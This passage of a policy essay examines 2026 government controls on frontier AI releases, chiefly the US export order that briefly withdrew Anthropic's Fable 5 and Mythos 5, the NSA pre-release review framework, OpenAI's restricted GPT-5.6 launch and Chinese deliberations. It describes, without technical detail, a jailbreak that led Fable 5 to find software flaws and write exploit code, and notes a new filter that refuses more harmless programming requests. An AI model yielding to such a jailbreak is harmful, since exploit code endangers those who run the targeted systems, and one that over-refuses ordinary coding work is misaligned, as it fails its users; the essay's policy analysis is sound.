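In the spring, Anthropic restricted its cyber model, Mythos, and OpenAI then limited access to its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Leicht takes OpenAI's decision as a sign that the Mythos restriction was not a one-off. By September OpenAI was willing to sell a stronger model, Astra, which it released with stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

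Whether a company sells a model with a dangerous capability therefore also depends on how confident it is in its safeguards. A company with a strong competitor may be willing to sell with less confidence, though one case can't show whether competition had that effect here.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research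 into more capable models, a measure the company calls experimental.

The two-week waiting period only slightly limits the internal use that would make withholding most attractive. If capability doubles every three months, it grows by about 11% in two weeks. After that, Anthropic's researchers may use the model while the public still can't, for as long as the filters fall short. To a foreign government, this would look much like a company keeping its best model for itself, even if the motive is safety. The pause does allow a restricted release, so some foreign organisations might still get access.

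Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the November measures do have a cost, and he announced them less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The new shareholders can do little to stop such decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which by law must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

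This structure lets Anthropic turn down sales that a normal company might feel obliged to make, but a foreign government can't use it to predict what Anthropic will do. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which could justify sharing a model with poor countries or keeping it from all of them. The company's plans also change fast. In late October, Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down on its own.

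OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research, use by staff and release to customers, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model can therefore pass the review for staff use and then wait, possibly for a long time, before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for earlier checks as well, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These reviews concern safety, not nationality, so a delay would affect customers in the United States as much as those abroad.

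Both companies still sell strong models in most of the world. Their conduct suggests that a developer far ahead would keep selling abroad, but that the models it sold would be weaker than its best one, and that this gap would widen as its lead grew. The evidence that the gap would widen is thin, because neither company has yet had a very large lead.

### When the developer's choice decides

A developer can keep a capability from a foreign state by refusing to sell only if it is clearly ahead and no open-weight model comes close. Otherwise the state can go to a competitor or run an open-weight model itself. Two leading developers can have the same effect if they refuse the same customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly did in the spring. The decision to refuse is the developer's own only if no government order settles it.

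*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mythos Preview came closest to meeting all the conditions, but only for about two months, from its launch in April until the US order in June, and it led in only one field.

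A large jump would widen the developer's lead over competitors and open-weight models, giving it more power over access. It would also make the model more valuable to the developer's own government. Leicht expects security agencies to want new models first, so they can learn which software flaws the models can find and perhaps use those flaws before anyone patches them. The developer's choice is therefore most likely to be decisive early in a jump, before officials understand what the company has or decide how to respond.

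A developer can refuse a foreign customer on its own, but it can sell to one only as long as its government allows the sale. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that future US orders, laws or regulations could stop it from serving customers linked to China and limit the deployment of its models.

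## The June 2026 order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic wrote that warning after an order had withdrawn two of its own models. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters to block dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for use in defending software. By the night of Friday 12 June, no customer anywhere could use either version.

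### Eighteen days

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a government licence to supply the two models to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as applying the requirement, until further notice, to "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites someone familiar with the company as saying it had 90 minutes to pull the models.

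The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic cut them off too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can guess a user's rough location from their internet connection, but that doesn't reveal whether an engineer in Seattle is Canadian or American. Anthropic kept selling older models, such as Opus 4.8.

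Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US institutions, some of them government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the control on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

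Sources differ by a day on when public access returned. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates the return to 30 June. Anthropic says the government lifted the controls that day and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The "18 days" in many reports is how long the controls were in force.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
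|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with others still under discussion |

The last entry matters most to a foreign government, because foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was then "coordinating" with Washington over when its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get the model.

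### What the letter rested on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS puts a kind of item on a public list, and a company that wants to export one looks up whether it needs a licence for the destination country.

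With an is-informed letter, BIS bypasses the list and tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public restriction. Commerce had never before used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

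Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order easily. The first is section 744.22 of the regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this section covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Canada and Britain are not among them. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible, but he wrote that such users might obtain them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

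That fear of diversion is the best argument for an order that reaches beyond the list of countries. An officer of Chinese military intelligence can work through a front company in Toronto, and if Anthropic can't tell an American from a Canadian, it is very unlikely to spot the officer. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a hostile army might want, which would leave little point in having the list.

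The second provision, from the act itself, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The same part of the act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology as emerging. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had taken these steps, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked who could decide to restore access, and by what criteria.

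Lutnick relied on the deemed-export rule to apply the order to foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the design as exported to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, so the order was a little narrower than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests.

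The deemed-export rule is hard on AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that an export control could lock out some of the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden White House, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule because of how it would affect domestic business.

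### The earlier control on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control AI models through the public list. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a category for model weights and capped the number of chips that companies could export to particular countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. McGuire describes the controls on models as unenforced, while the Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded. Either way, the list had no working entry for weights when Commerce wanted to act against Anthropic a year later.

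An entry for weights would not have helped much anyway, because it would not have covered customers with hosted access. It could only have stopped a developer from sending a copy of its model to a data centre abroad or letting a foreign employee handle the files. To restrict hosted access, Commerce had to treat use of the model as an export in itself, which is a much bigger claim than the one behind the rule it had just dropped.

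### Is an answer an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the user and the model exchange only text. The Harvard Law Review argues that calling this a "release" of the technology stretches the term considerably, and it relies mostly on BIS's own statements. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

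The essay also compares access to a model with access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make access to object code a controlled release, then the possibility of distilling a model does not make access to the model one either.

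The exception for object code concerns foreigners inside the United States, so this comparison helps the Canadian in Seattle but not the one in Toronto. The stronger argument for the Canadian in Toronto is that the model has not been sent anywhere.

The government's best reply is still distillation, which lets a customer copy much of a model's ability without seeing the weights. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this, which makes it awkward for the company to insist that access gives nothing away. But a rival learns almost nothing from a single answer, though it may learn a great deal from millions, so a rule aimed at distillation would target heavy, systematic use. Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian who asked Fable 5 one question. It also left Opus 4.8 on sale, although a rival could distil that model too, with less to gain.

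Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such software could therefore qualify, and the user plainly receives it. This avoids the argument about release, but it covers only dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use on these grounds, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention outputs.

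In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover them. The bill is decent evidence of that, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency thinks it already has.

Anthropic also had a possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated and it had made Fable 5 available to a very large number of people. This defence would have been difficult to reconcile with the argument about release. If customers never received the software, it is hard to say that Anthropic had disseminated it to them. A lawyer can still plead both arguments in case one fails.

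The government might have done better to use sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to bar some cloud services to Russia. But the emergency-powers act behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and said it would seek to have it suspended in the meantime.

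Its lawyers argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that the emergency-powers act could not support the order either. They also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for executive actions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential part of the suit, because the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

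Legion's claim of harm is weaker than its legal argument. It told the court that competitive ground lost during a suspension can't be regained. But its competitors lost Fable 5 on the same evening, and only those that had built on another developer's model gained an advantage over Legion.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company had asked the court to remove. In late July, Rasser still called the legal question unsettled. Such an order can be effective even if its legal basis is doubtful. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and faced criminal penalties, while even an urgent lawsuit takes weeks. If capability is rising fast, a government may only want to withhold the best model for a few weeks.

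### Two accounts of the trigger

Most reports begin on Thursday 11 June, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's partner and part-owner, but also its competitor. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to look for a jailbreak, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model.

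David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a serious jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so officials reluctantly imposed the export control. Sacks also said that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and had acted as a last resort. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

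Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws. In its fuller account on 30 June, it said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

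According to both accounts, Amodei spoke to officials by telephone before the letter arrived and told them that the jailbreak was not serious. One side took this as a technical judgement and the other as a refusal. The accounts conflict on how much warning Anthropic had, since the source close to the company said nobody had told it of a national security threat beforehand.

The evidence on the jailbreak's severity favours Anthropic's account, but most of it comes from the company itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings also thought they showed ordinary defensive work. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5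 before its release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

But officials may have been worried about a larger hole in the safeguards, rather than what the jailbreak had produced so far. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could do the same small task. Anthropic itself had said that nobody had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities, but that somebody probably would.

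Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two theories at issue in the order. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, it controls any model that has a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is on the market. The capability-based approach is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Another argument for it is that a capability can't be recalled once it has spread. But this approach also covers far more models. After a capability jump, it could cover the strongest model from every leading developer, and no developer claims to have perfect safeguards.

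In response, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The first score is Hoefer's incremental-risk test, so a government that prefers the other theory has little reason to accept the total. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests.

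### Retaliation, and the China report

Many people suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts how Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. When the export order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

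The ill feeling may well have made officials act sooner and listen less. It can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, because it had spent two months telling everyone how dangerous Mythos was and the government had come to believe it.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) separately reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The only source for this claim is one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

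Semafor later wrote that the concern was about Glasswing partners with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That is a milder claim than saying a Chinese group had used the model. When Lutnick referred to Chinese and Russian military intelligence, he was describing a risk and did not say that it had happened.

### Who lost access

The order reduced access least in the states it was supposed to target. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, as well as foreign subsidiaries controlled from those countries, so almost everyone who lost access lived in the United States or in a country not on the military-intelligence list. Chinese users who had evaded Anthropic's checks also lost the models, but they could still download Kimi.

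The order, which Washington issued on security grounds, cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, among others. The institute was evaluating both models at the time and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It was one of the few bodies that could have given an independent opinion on the jailbreak.

Axios reported that losing access to the models held back allies' cyber capabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Any attackers who relied on other tools were unaffected by the order.

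The exemption of 26 June, as Axios quotes it, covers the foreign employees of listed organisations without excluding any country. A Chinese citizen working for an approved American bank could apparently use Mythos 5 when the British government could not. This is odd, though it makes some sense if the aim is to make an American employer answerable for each user. It presumably displeased British officials, and Semafor found European and other allied officials frustrated at how much now depended on decisions in Washington.

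The order had smaller consequences for ordinary users. A researcher quoted in Ynet's *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* said a day and a half with the model had advanced her work in ways that would otherwise have taken much longer. Companies learned that a government could switch off a product they had built on. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would expect the same risk with future models from OpenAI and Google. A firm can limit the damage by keeping a second supplier, but if that supplier is American, the Commerce Department could also restrict its models.

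Controlling too much usually has this drawback. William Reinsch, who once ran the department's export controls, lists earlier cases in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among others, encouraged buyers to find other suppliers and encouraged other countries to become suppliers. He offers no better policy, since controlling too little lets the technology reach adversaries. McGuire complains of inconsistency, because Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips that make such models go to China.

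Eighteen days is too short to show whether customers really leave. It was long enough to show them what leaving would be for.

### One department's decision

Kessler told the House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order, and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. One department can therefore cut off all foreign customers in an afternoon, while a company that then applies for a licence to serve one of them may need approval from four. The procedure favours refusal, and the diplomats who would have to explain a cutoff to Canada or Japan have no guaranteed say in the decision.

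Restoring access was as discretionary as withdrawing it. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A foreign ministry would not read the word in its technical sense, and would find no condition in it that its own country could meet.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, a substantial share of computing power for official testing, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. It presented these commitments partly as an extension of its existing work. Allied governments had no part in the deal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written in one of the affected allied capitals, called the American approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

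Rasser thinks Congress should replace this with a review agency that has graded powers. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and some monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The order would lapse unless the agency confirmed its findings within 30 days. That would have suited the events of June much better than a worldwide shutdown. It would also make decisions easier for allies to predict, although an American agency would still put American security first.

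Kessler expected further rules on frontier releases, though he did not think more regulation would mean more security. He pointed to the voluntary testing framework in the president's June executive order, and said any developers who stayed out of it now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

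## Standing controls on releases in Washington and Beijing

The testing framework that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. An emergency order holds a model back for weeks, but a foreign government that expects to rely on American or Chinese models for years needs to know how officials will handle each new release. In 2026 both countries began to work that out.

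### Executive Order 14409

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has the central role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

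Under a voluntary process, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. An earlier version of the order had 90 days. If the government takes all 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for 13, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, ordinary customers wait 43 days. If frontier capability doubles every three months, it grows by about 39% in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2.7, so the same wait leaves outsiders much further behind during a jump.

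The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that improved suddenly in biology could stay under the threshold. So could one that was very good at AI research, although a model that programs well enough for that would probably be good at hacking too.

Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but the order has no such provision for allies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments, and nobody outside the framework seems to know. For a rival state, the worry is that the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, could get a head start from 30 days alone with a new model. The order calls for restrictions on how agencies use a model during the review but leaves the details to them. On 5 June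 Trump also signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to American national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's export controls. Lutnick used one of those powers against Anthropic, so he did not break the order, but his action made the disclaimer much less reassuring.

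Critics attacked the order from opposite sides within a week. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. Heath's objection looks stronger after June, because the government found a way to make companies cooperate without issuing a rule.

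### The first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through something like this process before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

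On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 companies a preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials had a case for holding back Sol, the strongest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. The restriction on Terra is harder to explain, because OpenAI described it as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, though it also reported that all three versions had improved at cyber tasks.

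Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government approved each one. If so, Washington had more say over this list than over the original Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic picked itself.

OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it as a long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners". CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and two days later OpenAI made all three versions public. Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during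 talks with U.S*).

The White House denied approving anything. An official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought these revealed the framework only "very partly". Around the end of October the White House declined to hand over key documents, despite a September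 agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to look for, and developers might train their models to stay just below the threshold. But deadlines and appeals don't need to be secret too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a public screen that developers could use to find out whether to expect a review, while the detailed tests stay classified. She notes that earlier US rules and bills set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations of training compute, while the EU uses 10^25.

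A compute threshold would help a foreign ministry predict which models would be delayed. It would work worst if the jump came from better methods, because a developer could then build a much more capable model without using more compute. De Mooy would therefore combine the threshold with tests of dangerous abilities and checks for changes made after the main training run.

### Whether this is licensing

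Two think tanks with different politics say the American arrangement is licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a licence. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also argues at length that the arrangement amounts to licensing.

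In an ordinary licensing system, a company must get permission before it acts, officials can refuse or set conditions, and a company that goes ahead anyway faces a penalty. OpenAI's experience fits the first two features fairly well: it delayed a planned launch, changed something, and launched once officials were satisfied. The penalty is harder to show because nobody is known to have threatened OpenAI. Conner argues that no threat was needed, since OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic's best models off the market. Lawyers at HSF Kramer also describe a voluntary review backed by the threat of sudden export controls.

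"Licensing in practice" is a fair name for how the strongest models reached the public in June and July. It is more of a guess for later models, because the process is secret and outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for changes or whether any developer said no. The evidence also covers only two companies in one month, when officials had no settled procedure, and OpenAI called its limited preview a short-term step. Fear of losing its models as Anthropic did can't be the only reason OpenAI cooperated, since Axios's source said it had been working with the administration on the release since before that happened.

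The threat would also give the government less hold over domestic releases if developers could check customers' nationality, a limit that Conner does not dwell on. Export controls apply to foreigners, and the June order shut out Americans only because Anthropic could not check nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check nationality could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. Foreign customers would then be worse off than they were in June, because officials might issue such an order more readily if it no longer angered American customers.

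### Proposed laws

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent restricted American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. It would also give Commerce a firmer basis for controlling foreign use of AI models, because it would help settle whether using controlled technology over the internet can count as an export. That question was the weakest point in the order against Anthropic. Commerce would still have to make the model itself a controlled item, by putting it on the public list or sending another is-informed letter.

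The bill would strengthen the power with little guidance on when to use it on a model, which is a weakness from an ally's point of view. A Canadian hospital would have less chance of winning in court and would get no more warning than it does now. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill on model releases that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have struggled to meet that standard in June with a jailbreak whose known results weaker models could reproduce. But a court standard for releases would not protect foreign customers unless it also bound the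 Commerce Department when it used export controls.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had a point about the evaluators, who would not need a licence even though much would depend on their judgement. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It is awkward, too, that Anthropic was drafting limits on a power the government had used against it four months earlier.

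Conner proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. If the disclosure had to cover export controls, this would be better for foreign customers than either bill, because they would at least learn why they were cut off.

### What Beijing could already control

China's Ministry of Commerce has published a catalogue of sensitive technologies since 2001. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited category and need a licence to export those in the restricted category. They can export anything else freely but must register the contract, according to the ministry's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), a statement on an earlier revision. Beijing has a separate licensing system for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025) compares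 it with the catalogue.

China's export-control catalogue already covered some AI. In 2020 Beijing added personalised recommendation technology, which gave it a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. Officials can look up the buyer and the contract in a sale like that, but there is no buyer or contract when a developer posts weights online for anyone to download.

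The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (July 2026) that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who could use it. They did have less targeted powers. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

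### The July meetings

By early July, China's Commerce Ministry had spent about a month discussing foreign access to AI models with leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials suggested limiting access to the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including some unreleased ones. They also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who can fund start-ups. They had not decided anything, and the limits might apply only to future models.

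Two of the sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Beijing can't stop Mythos by keeping its own models at home, but Trivium argues that the worry is still a reason to do so, because an open-weight model as strong as Mythos would be available to everyone, including Americans who can't get Mythos itself. Some of them might use it to attack China. Others might use it to attack third countries, which would then blame Beijing.

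However, Chinese models have spread abroad because they are cheap and good enough for many low-risk jobs. Trivium warned that cutting off all new releases could wreck this advantage. A possible compromise had appeared in May, when legal experts proposed three tiers of control in a Supreme People's Court journal. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would never go public, or would stay in China.

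### The October draft

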